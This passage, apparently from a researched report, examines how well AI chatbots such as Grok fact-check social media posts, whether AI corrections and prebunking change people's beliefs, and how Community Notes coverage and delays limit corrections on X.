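*Do Androids Dream of Corrective Tweets?*, an observational study presented in April 2026, found the same pattern in Grok's answers about political misinformation. The answers were least accurate when a false claim first appeared and improved as experts responded to it.

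Grok had more professional checks to draw on by the next war, which began on February 28, 2026. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* reports that Grok mentioned Factnameh, ASL19's Persian-language fact-checking service, three times the day before the war and 147 times on its first day. By the ceasefire on April 8, the total was 560, in 17 languages. Some of these replies were about real footage of a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, which other users wrongly claimed came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh had begun checking the footage within hours, so the wait for professional evidence can be short if fact-checkers are already following the subject.

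ASL19 counted only replies that mentioned its own service, so its figures can't show how often Grok was right. It acknowledges that Grok sometimes missed manipulated images. It also cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did. Blocking these programs can prevent chatbots from retrieving published fact-checks.

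### Asking before and after a fact-check

Full Fact tested more directly how publishing a fact check affects AI answers. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models shortly before publishing their article and again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after.

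Of the 33 early errors, 27 concerned images or videos. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model all accepted a fake picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane as real. The newest Gemini model in the test made the opposite mistake when it identified real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated. An answer about King Charles supposedly intervening in London's affairs cited fake news articles as evidence.

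Publishing a fact-check often helped. All the models that had accepted the Ryanair picture corrected their answers once Full Fact's article was online. But other errors persisted, and after Grok dropped a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, it wrongly stated that he was not the mayor.

Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a connection meant for software developers instead of the ordinary ChatGPT service, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images and videos themselves. Google made a similar complaint about the connection and said the Gemini models were out of date. It said that when it put the same claims to the Gemini website, the answers "consistently debunked" them. X did not respond.

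The objection about links is reasonable, because a chatbot that can't open a post has to guess at its contents. Google's retest is less convincing because it took place after Full Fact had contacted the company about the errors, when the published articles could have supplied the answers. The retest therefore can't show how the website would have responded when the claims were new.

Caulfield's overnight test in November 2026 gives more reason for optimism about images. In one case, his agent matched a new post's picture of the wrestler John Cena in a red dress to a 2023 photograph from a film set, in which Cena wore different clothes. The agent had spent time tracing the original, while Full Fact's reporters asked general-purpose chatbots a question and took the answer. A thorough search can therefore settle whether some new posts are true before any fact-checker has looked at them, but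 it can't do this for an event that nobody has documented.

Similarly, Indicator suggests that Grok may be right more often than wrong across many posts, but strongly advises against relying on a single answer about fast-moving news or images of war.

### Checking on request and labelling every post

How far readers can trust a checker's verdicts depends on both its accuracy and the share of the posts it checks that are false. In Wack and Warren's study, 51.4% of Grok's true-or-false verdicts were "true" and 48.6% were "false." Suppose users ask a checker about 1,000 posts, of which 486 are false, and it is right 85% of the time on both true and false posts. It labels 413 of the false posts and 77 of the 514 true posts "false," so about 84% of its "false" verdicts are right.

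Suppose a platform uses the same checker to label 1,000 posts from an ordinary feed, of which only 50 are false. The checker correctly labels about 43 of those 50 as false, but it also wrongly labels about 143 true posts as false.

| | Posts users ask about | Every post in a feed |
|---|---|---|
| False posts per 1,000 | 486 | 50 |
| False posts labelled false | 413 | 43 |
| True posts labelled false | 77 | 143 |
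| Share of "false" verdicts that are right | 84% | 23% |
| Share of "true" verdicts that are right | 86% | 99% |

The checker is equally accurate in both cases, but in the feed more than three quarters of its "false" labels are wrong. If $a$ is its accuracy and $q$ is the share of posts that are false, the share of "false" verdicts that are right is:

$$\frac{aq}{aq + (1-a)(1-q)}$$

The platform would need a checker that is correct about 99% of the time to make labels on the whole feed as trustworthy as answers given on request.

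The 486 comes from Grok's verdicts, some of which are wrong. Correcting for this makes little difference: if Grok were right 85% of the time, its verdicts would imply that 480 of the 1,000 posts were really false. A larger uncertainty is whether its accuracy would be the same in an ordinary feed. Many posts there, such as holiday photos, are easy to judge, so the false-alarm rate could be much lower than 15%. But it would have to be very low to make up for the shortage of false posts.

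This is a strong reason to prefer checking posts on request, or checking those that many users have flagged, as the AI writers for Community Notes do. A platform that wants to check everything could use AI to pick posts for closer review and show readers no result until a second check confirms the problem.

### What to say about a death after a vaccination

Even a perfectly accurate checker could mislead readers about the Chicago Tribune's story on the doctor. Rating it "false" would be wrong because the doctor did die, and anyone who confirmed the death would have reason to distrust the checker. But rating it "true" would seem to endorse what many readers took from the headline, that the vaccine had killed him. Headlines of this kind may have discouraged more people from getting vaccinated than flagged falsehoods did.

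The headline leaves out the base rate. Suppose 10 million people get vaccinated, and people like them normally die at a rate of 2.5 per 1,000 a year. The number who would die within two weeks by chance is:

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0025 \times \frac{14}{365} \approx 960$$

The death rate here is an assumption, and a real answer would use official rates for the ages of the people vaccinated. The headline is also about "healthy" people, who die at a lower rate, but if half of the 10 million were healthy and died at a fifth of the average rate, about 96 of them would still die in those two weeks.

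The calculation shows that a death soon after vaccination is weak evidence of harm, but it doesn't prove that the vaccine was safe. Chance would typically move the total of 960 deaths up or down by about 31, its square root. If the vaccine killed one person in 100,000, it would add 100 deaths, enough to stand out. If it killed one in a million, the ten extra deaths would be too few to distinguish from chance. Investigators would then have to look at deaths from each cause, since ten extra deaths from a condition that normally kills one person in the group would be easy to see.

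A useful answer could fit in a few sentences:

> The death is real, but the article says its cause was uncertain. The timing alone doesn't show that the vaccine was responsible. Among 10 million people with an ordinary death rate of 2.5 per 1,000 a year, about 960 would die in any two weeks even if no one were vaccinated. Finding out whether vaccination adds to that number requires comparing deaths among vaccinated people with the number expected, especially deaths from the same cause.

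To write this kind of correction, a checker must recognise a claim that the post only implies, find the right comparison group, and avoid treating reassurance about the average as a verdict on one person's death. The tests by Renault, DeVerna, Arya and their colleagues scored verdicts on stated claims, so they give little indication of how well AI does this. People already write such corrections. Among posts that Grok judged true but that displayed a Community Note marking them as misleading, Wack and Warren found that 37.4% of the notes added context, questioned the framing or corrected a side detail without disputing the central claim.

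### When no public evidence exists

A base rate can't help with the Springfield story while nobody knows whether any cat was killed, and it can't help much when someone blames a vaccine for an illness that only their doctor could confirm. In such cases, the most accurate answer is that public evidence doesn't settle the claim. The answer should also explain where the story came from and who might know more. For a new event, it should include the time of the search, because an official statement an hour later could change the answer.

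Chatbots can reply that they could not verify a claim. During the 2025 war between Israel and Iran, a post claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. DFRLab examined more than 170 of Grok's replies about the claim and found that they consistently said Grok could not verify it.

Such restraint seems uncommon. In Wack and Warren's sample from early 2026, Grok gave a mixed verdict on 20.0% of the posts it answered questions about and declined to judge only 2.1%. Nobody knows how many of the posts were impossible to verify, so the share it should have declined to judge could be higher or lower. But platforms have an incentive to make their chatbots answer everything. A user who asks "is this true?" wants a yes or a no, and a platform that measures whether users liked the reply may train its chatbot to give one.

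## Whether AI corrections change what people believe

Early evidence on whether readers believe AI fact-checks was discouraging. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half of them true. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw only the headlines. Others also saw fact-checks written by people, fact-checks written by ChatGPT, or a button that revealed ChatGPT's fact-check.

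The researchers used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. It correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines and was unsure about the other two. But it confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, called four false and was unsure about the other 13.

People who always saw ChatGPT's answers scored 4.5 percentage points lower on discernment than people who saw none, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Giving people a button to see the answers made almost no difference. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, mostly because people believed more of the true headlines, but hardly changed belief in the false ones.

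People did respond to ChatGPT, but the clearest effects on belief came from its failures. Belief fell by 12.75 points for the four true headlines that it called false, and rose by 9.12 points for the two false headlines that it was unsure about. Those were a fifth of the true headlines and a tenth of the false ones, so together they lowered discernment by about:

$$0.2 \times 12.75 + 0.1 \times 9.12 \approx 3.5 \text{ points}$$

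Six headlines therefore account for most of the 4.5-point difference. A checker that catches nearly every false claim can still be useless to readers if it can't identify true ones. Current chatbots can search the web for evidence, so the 2024 result is a poor guide to their effect, but it is still a good reason to test them on true claims as well as false ones.

### Newer models and partisan readers

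Renault and colleagues got a better result when they tested AI fact-checks on 1,592 Americans. The checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a check came from Grok, which didn't happen with Perplexity. On X, the chatbot's name is always visible, and the people who ask Grok for checks are much more likely to be Republicans, while Perplexity's users lean Democratic.

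A chatbot's political reputation can weaken its corrections. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, looked for people who held economic views that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each of the 2,144 participants then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Beforehand, some read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. The strongest version added a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

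Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly to the warnings. People who saw the strongest one wrote and argued more, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention. The chatbot kept most of its influence, but a politician can evidently use a short message to make supporters somewhat more resistant to its corrections.

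AI may still have an advantage over professional fact-checkers among people who consider the professionals biased. Hegemann's *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation* describes an experiment at the London School of Economics with 1,450 Republicans, recruited in September 2025. They scrolled through 17 posts on an imitation of Facebook, each endorsing a real statement by Donald Trump. Twelve of the statements were false or misleading and five were true. Some posts, chosen at random, had labels giving context, attributed to fact-checkers, other users or AI.

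| Label on a false post | Change in the chance of engagement, from 57.5% without a label |
|---|---|
| From fact-checkers | −1.0 points (not statistically significant) |
| From other users | −2.1 points |
| From AI | −2.3 points |

Hegemann had predicted that AI labels would do worst, partly because in a 2020 experiment they had made Republicans more willing to share false news. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025), Hegemann suggests that Republicans may now see AI as less biased than the alternatives, though the paper's experiment didn't test that explanation. The labels also helped people tell true posts from false ones. Participants engaged with true posts 1.5 points more often than with false ones when there were no labels, and 4.4 points more often when there were.

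These effects are small and concern behaviour rather than belief. Engagement included comments and every kind of reaction, so an angry reply to a false post counted the same as a share. Participants could also have believed a post they ignored.

### Warning people before they meet a rumour

Prebunking means giving people a weakened version of a false claim, with the facts against it, before they encounter the claim itself. An expert normally has to write each warning. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) asked whether AI could write them instead. Washington University and Caltech publicised the finished study in October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections.

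The researchers refined instructions for a language model and supplied it with official information on election security. Linegar explains in Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* that the hard part was getting the model to describe a rumour clearly without making it persuasive. They ran the experiment before the 2024 election with 4,293 registered voters. Some read an AI-written warning about one of five rumours, such as one about election hacking, while others read an AI-written article about remote work. Everyone then read a persuasive article promoting the rumour. Savat (2026) reports in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* that these articles were adapted from real ones on the right-wing site Breitbart.

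On a scale from 0 to 10, average belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among people without a warning and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 among those who had read one. The difference is about half a point, and nearly all of it comes from the warning keeping the Breitbart article from raising belief. The warning barely reduced the belief people already had. The effect was smaller but still detectable a week later. Warnings that a person had reviewed worked no better than purely AI-written ones.

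The same team then compared articles with chatbots in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026). They gave 5,432 voters either a warning about election rumours or unrelated material, mostly through a chatbot. The warnings lowered belief in the rumours by 0.32 points at first and by 0.20 points when the team asked again after the election. Articles seemed to work about as well as the chatbot, but only 624 people were in the article groups, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

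Belief in rumours on a second topic, which the warnings had not addressed, fell by 0.48 points. Linegar and colleagues see this as a sign of broader resistance to election rumours, which would mean that a warning about one rumour partly protects against the next. But they measured it only for closely related claims about voter fraud and voter rolls. Prebunking is much better suited to rumours that return at every election than to a new story about a neighbour, such as the one about a cat in Springfield, because nobody could have prepared a specific warning about it.

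### Conversations about conspiracy theories

The largest effects come from conversations about something the person already believes. In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and then discuss it with a chatbot. Their later paper, *Just the Facts* (2026), reports that belief fell by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in the two experiments, and that the effect was still there two months later. Corrections usually have modest effects, which are even smaller among committed believers.

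Participants may have changed their minds because they deferred to a machine that seemed neutral, enjoyed a patient and friendly conversation, gave in to the amount of text, or found the facts persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues removed possible causes one at a time. Participants named a theory and their reasons for believing it, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The first experiment used GPT-4 with 1,290 people, and the second used GPT-5.2 with 903.

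| Version | Average fall in belief, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Original conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's responses about half as long | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
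| Original conversation | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, with no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated subject | 1.4 |

Only the ban on evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. In that version, the AI still told people that their theory was false, but it used analogies, stories and emotional appeals instead. It made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Across the conversations, belief fell further when the AI rebutted the person's claims or cited sources. Rapport and storytelling were not associated with larger drops in belief.

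The single message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect (plausible range 58% to 101%). That is encouraging for fact-checks on social media, where few people will debate a chatbot for several rounds. It is also consistent with the election study's comparison of articles and chatbots.

The other versions may have mattered more than they appear to. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, which is over half of the original effect. If telling people about the AI's aims reduced its influence by 28%, as the strongest warning about political bias did in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the difference would be about 3 points, which the test would probably miss. The two studies are therefore compatible. Evidence accounts for most of the AI's influence, but suspicion of the source can still meaningfully reduce it.

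Most people still did not abandon their theory. Average belief after the GPT-5.2 conversation was 65.9 out of 100, and 23% of those who had leaned towards believing ended up leaning against. The participants had also agreed to complete a survey for pay, while someone on X can scroll past a correction in a second.

### A verdict and an explanation

Suppose someone believes that NASA faked the Moon landings because the flag appears to wave where there is no air. Labeling the claim "false" doesn't address that reason. In one of Costello and colleagues' conversations, the AI explained that a horizontal rod along the top edge held the flag out. This gives the person another explanation for what they saw that they can check.

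Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows why this should matter:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

A reader who is 80% sure of a claim puts the odds that it is true at 4 to 1. If a chatbot calls the claim false, and the reader thinks such verdicts are right 60% of the time, the verdict multiplies those odds by 0.4/0.6. They fall to about 2.7 to 1, so the reader is still 73% sure. If the chatbot instead gives three independent facts, each twice as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, the odds fall to 1 to 2, or 33%. A reader who thinks the chatbot is right only half the time should ignore a bare verdict but can still check the facts.

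These numbers are invented, and real people moved much less, but the example shows why the effect of a detailed answer should depend less on trust. Costello and colleagues found this pattern when they combined three experiments. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but even among people with low trust, the conversation reduced belief by 10.7 points more than an unrelated conversation did.

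In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied the detail and tone of AI answers. Their 304 participants rated factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. Responses with more facts, statistics and sources changed beliefs more, especially when the tone was moderately confident. Very confident responses also changed beliefs, but less often got people to switch sides.

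Many participants' beliefs moved in the opposite direction from the AI's answer, often because they misunderstood which side it took. This happened more when the AI sounded unsure. In DeVerna and colleagues' study, participants also became more inclined to believe false headlines when ChatGPT was unsure, although that result comes from two headlines. So if an AI says that nobody can verify an anecdote, some readers may take that as mild support for it. A reply that explains what evidence is missing should be harder to misread than "I can't confirm this", but these experiments did not compare the two.

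A public reply also can't be tailored to everyone who reads it. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, the AI had each person's reasons for believing the theory, and even the shorter conversations contained 588 words. A Community Note is limited to 280 characters, or roughly 50 words, and has to serve thousands of readers with different reasons. The AI also needs facts to offer. There are decades of evidence about the Moon landings, but in the first hours of the Springfield rumour a chatbot could have said little except that the story was third-hand.

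### The power to mislead

Whatever makes a correction persuasive can make a falsehood just as persuasive to readers who don't check it. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which misleading AI-written explanations convinced people more than accurate ones did. The misleading explanations increased belief in false claims and reduced belief in true ones.

An AI answer can mislead even without stating anything new. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 Americans a mock search results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a given topic had the same 12 results, four describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral. Some pages also had a 100-word AI summary of those results that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms.

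Compared with pages without a summary, the summary of benefits made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable on a six-point scale, and the summary of harms made them 0.40 points less favourable. Each change is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The summary of harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while the summary of benefits had no clear effect on either. The summary of harms changed attitudes more at the top of the page, where Google normally puts its Overviews, than in the middle.

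The summaries generally had more effect on people who trusted AI more. For the summaries of benefits, trust increased the effect on attitudes and intentions. For the summaries of harms, it increased the effect on intentions and policy views but not on attitudes. The people who benefit most from a good correction may therefore also be the most vulnerable to a slanted answer.

Participants couldn't click on the results or choose their own search, and the sites had invented names. In a real search, a familiar hospital's name below the summary might have limited its influence. Still, the full page had evidence on both sides, and a one-sided summary of it was enough to change attitudes. The Chicago Tribune's headline about the doctor did something similar with a single true case. Checking each sentence of an AI answer for accuracy would miss this kind of error.

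### Whether to correct a story with a story

If people remember stories longer than statistics, fact-checkers might do better to tell stories too. Ecker, Butler and Hamby tested this idea in three experiments with 2,279 people (*You don't have to tell a story!*, 2020). They wrote each correction as both a factual account and a story, with the same relevant information in each. In one example, people first read that arson had caused a wildfire. In the factual version of the correction, an investigation had traced the fire to a power line brought down when a rotten pole fell. In the story version, a fire chief inspected the scene, found the pole, noticed the rot and worked out what had happened.

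The other experiments used common myths and politically controversial claims. In all three, some participants answered questions immediately and others two days later, because a story might help only once people had begun to forget. The stories worked no better than the factual corrections at either time, though Ecker and colleagues had expected them to work better.

The two studies made different comparisons, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the story-statistic gap. Graeber and colleagues compared a bare number with a detailed account of one person's experience. Ecker and colleagues compared two corrections that both contained concrete details and explained what had caused the fire. The rotten pole may have been memorable enough on its own that adding a fire chief brought no further benefit.

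The memory experiments offer some support for this reading, since a statistic's effect lasted longer when people imagined a typical review, even without a plot or character. People may only need something concrete to connect a statistic to. *Just the Facts* also suggests this, because the AI persuaded people with specific facts about their theory and did badly when it offered stories instead of evidence.

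A correction that explains the base rate behind the doctor's death therefore wouldn't need a second anecdote about someone who was vaccinated and stayed well. That anecdote would be just as unrepresentative as the first and would teach readers to settle the question by trading anecdotes. The best format is still uncertain, because Ecker and colleagues didn't include a correction that gave only a statistic, and Graeber and colleagues didn't study corrections.

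### What people trust AI to check

People's trust in AI fact-checkers depends on the task. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Penn State and elsewhere showed 291 Americans six headlines as social media posts, with labels from either an AI system or human fact-checkers. Some labels cited contradicting evidence, some pointed to suspicious wording, and some gave no explanation.

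Overall, people trusted AI and human fact-checkers equally. They considered AI objective and accurate but thought it lacked human judgment, and the two views cancelled out. They trusted AI more to spot warning signs in a post's language, and humans more to piece together evidence from several sources. They preferred either kind of explanation to none.

This preference doesn't match what the tools do well. Suspicious wording reveals little about whether an anecdote is true, since people can describe real events hysterically or invented ones calmly. The better AI checkers search for sources and compare them, which people would rather leave to humans. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, thinks AI can sift through evidence much more efficiently than people assume. If so, a checker could earn some of the trust readers now withhold by showing which sources it compared. But if readers didn't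 look at those sources, showing them would only make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Vivid anecdotes and longer delays

Most of these experiments stopped within minutes, and none concentrated on the kind of personal story that does well on social media.

| Experiment | What the AI's answer or warning was about | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| DeVerna and colleagues | Political headlines | Immediately |
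| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Economic misconceptions | Immediately |
| Xu and colleagues | Four health topics | Immediately |
| Linegar and colleagues, both experiments | Election rumours | About a week |
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Conspiracy theories | Two months |

Testing people immediately after they read something can favour the wrong format, as it would have done in the memory research. A chatbot's correction could look strong at first and then fade faster than the anecdote it corrected. The two-month result shows that the effect of a correction can last. But those participants had spent several rounds discussing a belief of their own, and the effect of a two-sentence reply under a stranger's post may not last as long.

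Corrections of anecdotes also need a different measure of success. The doctor's story is true, so correcting it should change what readers conclude about vaccines, not whether they believe he died. An experiment could show people true and false anecdotes, follow each with a bare verdict, a detailed explanation or nothing, and ask about the general risk immediately, a week later and two months later. It should also show some participants the anecdote again without the correction, because rumours usually return that way. People can understand a correction and still partly believe what it corrected, and seeing the story again might strengthen that belief.

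## Whether corrections reach readers and slow the spread of posts

Researchers show participants corrections in experiments, but most people who see a doubtful post on social media never see a correction, and those who do may see it only after the post has done most of its spreading.

### How many doubted posts get a note

Wack and Warren could measure this well because at least one person had asked for a check of every post in their data. They took a random tenth of the replies on X in January and February 2026 that asked Grok whether a post was true or correct, a sample of 47,899 requests. After they removed deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies, which Community Notes seldom covers, 29,294 posts remained. Nobody had written a note on 84.4% of them.

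| | Share of posts | Share of all likes on those posts |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wrote a note | 15.6% | 33.6% |
| X displayed a note | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| X displayed a note, among posts Grok judged false | 7.0% | 11.1% |
| X displayed a note, among posts Grok judged true | 1.6% | 2.1% |

Contributors concentrate on popular posts, but most of their notes on these posts stay hidden. Among the most-liked fifth of posts, 34.4% had a note, but only 6.2% had a visible one. Grok gave about thirty answers for every post on which X displayed a note.

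These figures may slightly understate coverage because Wack and Warren left out the 11.5% of posts that were no longer online. Some of these may have been deleted by their authors after a note appeared, which verified users do particularly quickly, according to the University of Rochester. But other counts are similar. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the false posts it reviewed before the 2026 midterm elections. Among posts that Grok judged false, 93.0% had no visible note. Coverage on Instagram may be lower still. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found notes on 3% of the posts that one fact-checking site had debunked.

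### How far Grok's verdicts can serve as a measure

Grok rated 19,042 of the posts true or false, and 51.4% of those true. Wack and Warren conclude that people on X doubt accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones. This conclusion depends on whether Grok was right, unlike the coverage figures for all posts.

Readers can seldom check Grok's verdicts for themselves, since fewer than a third of its answers named or linked a source. Wack and Warren used Perplexity as a second judge and corrected the share of true posts with this formula:

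$$q = p\,a_T + (1-p)(1-a_F)$$

Here $p$ is the share that Grok judged true, which is 46.9% when each request is counted separately. Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts ($a_T$) and 79.8% of its "false" ones ($a_F$). The corrected share, $q$, is 50.2%, with a plausible range of 46% to 54%. It is close to $p$ because the disagreements in the two directions nearly cancel out.

That is reassuring only if Perplexity doesn't make the same mistakes as Grok. A share close to half is also what a judge would produce by tossing a coin, so the number itself is no evidence that the judge is any good. Suppose Grok recognises 85% of true posts but also calls 30% of false posts true. The real share of true posts would then be:

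$$\frac{0.514 - 0.30}{0.85 - 0.30} \approx 39\%$$

There is some sign that AI fact-checkers wrongly judge misleading posts to be true. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) cites an early version of Renault and colleagues' study, in which Grok and Perplexity rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that Community Notes had marked as misleading. Some of those notes will have objected to the framing of a true claim, so not all of these verdicts were mistakes. The safest conclusion is that a large minority, and perhaps half, of the posts people doubt are true.

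### The rule against confirming true posts

X never displays notes that confirm a post, so Community Notes can't help with any of those true posts. Contributors still wrote 2,981 confirming notes on 1,557 of the posts in Wack and Warren's data.

X stopped giving confirming notes a status in March 2022, explaining that raters often said the post didn't need a note. Ratings from that year give this explanation little support. Raters gave "not needed" as a reason in 11.2% of their unfavourable ratings of confirming notes, compared with 49.4% for notes that flagged a post. X began giving confirming notes statuses again later in 2022, but never the one needed for display. It says it plans to let them qualify for display eventually.

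Simply removing the rule could do harm, though, because about as many confirming notes defended false posts as true ones. Raters marked confirming notes "helpful" more often than flagging notes (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%), but they did so slightly more often on posts that Grok judged false (62.2%) than on posts it judged true (58.6%). X requires approval from raters who usually disagree, which might filter out confirming notes on false posts, but these raw shares can't show whether it would.

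### Who sees Grok's answers

Grok's answers might fill the gap when notes are scarce, since they are public and arrive quickly. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 answers from the chatbot's first three months on X, March to May 2025. The median answer got 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. For a post with 100,000 views, that is fewer than one view of the answer per 2,000 views of the post.

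The reason is probably that Grok's answers appear deep in threads. About 80% of requests were replies within an existing thread, which put the answer another level down, where people scrolling through a feed won't see it. A few answers had large audiences, so the median can't show how many people Grok reaches in total. But a typical answer is seen by few people other than the person who asked.

Grok's fact-checks also often arrive hours after a post appears, because people are slow to ask for them. In this sample, Grok replied in a median of 2.7 minutes, but people asked it to verify something a median of six hours after the post appeared. Much of a popular post's audience may have seen it by then. Notes took far longer, becoming visible a median of 21 hours after the post. In 85.7% of cases where a note eventually appeared, somebody had asked Grok first.

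Grok and Community Notes mostly deal with different posts. Only 4.9% of the posts that people asked Grok about had any note, and 10.0% of those where they asked it to verify a claim. Wack and Warren found a higher share, 15.6%, but they studied a later period and only verification requests. After adjusting for popularity and subject, Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more questions to Grok were no more likely to get a visible note. Contributors evidently don't treat a large number of these questions as a reason to write one.

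### Whether Grok reduced note-writing

People wrote fewer Community Notes after Grok launched, so Grok's fact-checks, which very few people see, may be replacing notes that everyone can see. A working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, described by Indicator, used the three months before the launch to project how Community Notes would have developed without Grok. In the three months after the launch, requests for notes, active contributors, notes and ratings all fell significantly below the projection.

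This is suggestive, but the method cannot separate Grok's effect from that of anything else that changed in March 2025. The projection would also be too high if the three earlier months, which included an American presidential inauguration, were unusually busy. Renault and colleagues saw the same fall in their data and said they had no evidence of a causal effect.

Other explanations are that Community Notes was already declining and that writing for it had become less rewarding. The share of notes that X published fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, according to Indicator. Output could also drop sharply if some of the most prolific authors lost interest. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the top 1% of authors had written 36% of all helpful notes since 2024.

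Wack and Warren counted about 1.05 million notes in 2024, 810,000 in 2025 and 877,000 in 2026 up to October 1. AI accounts now submit notes in bulk, so the rebound doesn't show that people returned to writing them. The timing of the earlier fall fits the idea that people ask Grok instead of writing notes, but nobody has shown that Grok caused it. To isolate Grok's effect, researchers would need to compare groups of users who gained access to it at different times.

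### What a visible note does to a post

Posts on X spread less after a Community Note appears on them. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, followed posts from March to June 2023. They compared each post that received a visible note with a weighted mix of posts that had been spreading in a similar way but had no visible note. After the note appeared, the posts with notes received 46.1% fewer reposts and 13.5% fewer views than the comparison posts.

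Over the whole life of a post, the reductions were only 11.6% for reposts and 5.5% for views, because a note can't undo what happened before it appeared. If $r$ is the reduction after the note and $s$ is the share of reposts that would have come after it, the overall reduction is:

$$L = s\,r$$

With $L$ at 11.6% and $r$ at 46.1%, $s$ is about 25%, so on average roughly three quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared. The same response from readers would have cut total reposts by 28% if the note had appeared with 60% of them still to come, and by less than 5% with only 10% to come.

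A weaker warning shown from the start could therefore reduce sharing more than a strong one added late. Glauser describes an experiment with more than 14,000 Americans in which labels reduced people's willingness to share false headlines by about 25%, and by more than 16% among those who distrusted fact-checkers. If people on X reacted the same way to a label shown from the first minute, it would prevent about twice as many reposts as the average note. That assumption is generous, because people pay more attention to labels in experiments than when scrolling.

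Notes also shortened the chains through which posts spread, possibly because people at the end of a chain tend to see the post last, after the note has appeared. But Slaughter and colleagues studied posts that raters had agreed about, and a note on a more divisive post might have less effect.

Notes can reduce the spread of individual posts without having a detectable effect across the platform. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no evidence that introducing the system had significantly reduced engagement with misleading tweets, and suggested that notes came too late. Low coverage also limits the overall effect. If 7% of false posts get a note and each loses 11.6% of its reposts, false posts as a group lose about 0.8% of their reposts. This calculation combines figures from different years and treats all posts as equally popular,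 but a change of that size would be very hard to detect.

Most of the delay comes from waiting for raters. In Wack and Warren's data, the first note on a post came a median of half an hour after the first question to Grok, while the first visible note came after 7.3 hours. Having AI write the notes doesn't solve this. R Street (2026) found that AI-written notes took 6.0 hours to receive a verdict and human-written notes took 6.3 hours.

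### Three places to put a check

| Placement | Who sees it | When | Effect on the post's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's reply to a question | Mainly the person who asked | Within minutes of the question, but often hours after the post | No penalty, and the question itself counts as a reply |
| Note attached to the post | Everyone who sees the post from then on | Usually hours after people first doubt the post | No direct penalty, but people repost it less |
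| AI answer in a search engine | People who leave the feed to search | Whenever they search, if the search engine shows an answer | None |

Because X's formula rewards predicted replies, asking "@grok is this true?" could even help a doubtful post, unless X discounts such questions.

Of the three, only an attached note reaches people who had no doubts. It misses everyone who scrolled past before it appeared, unless X contacts them. In July 2026 Elon Musk announced that X would message users directly about updates to Community Notes, although Hutchinson (2026), in *X will DM users about Community Notes updates*, points out that X seems to have done this before. Such messages could help people who had shared or liked a post, but most viewers do neither.

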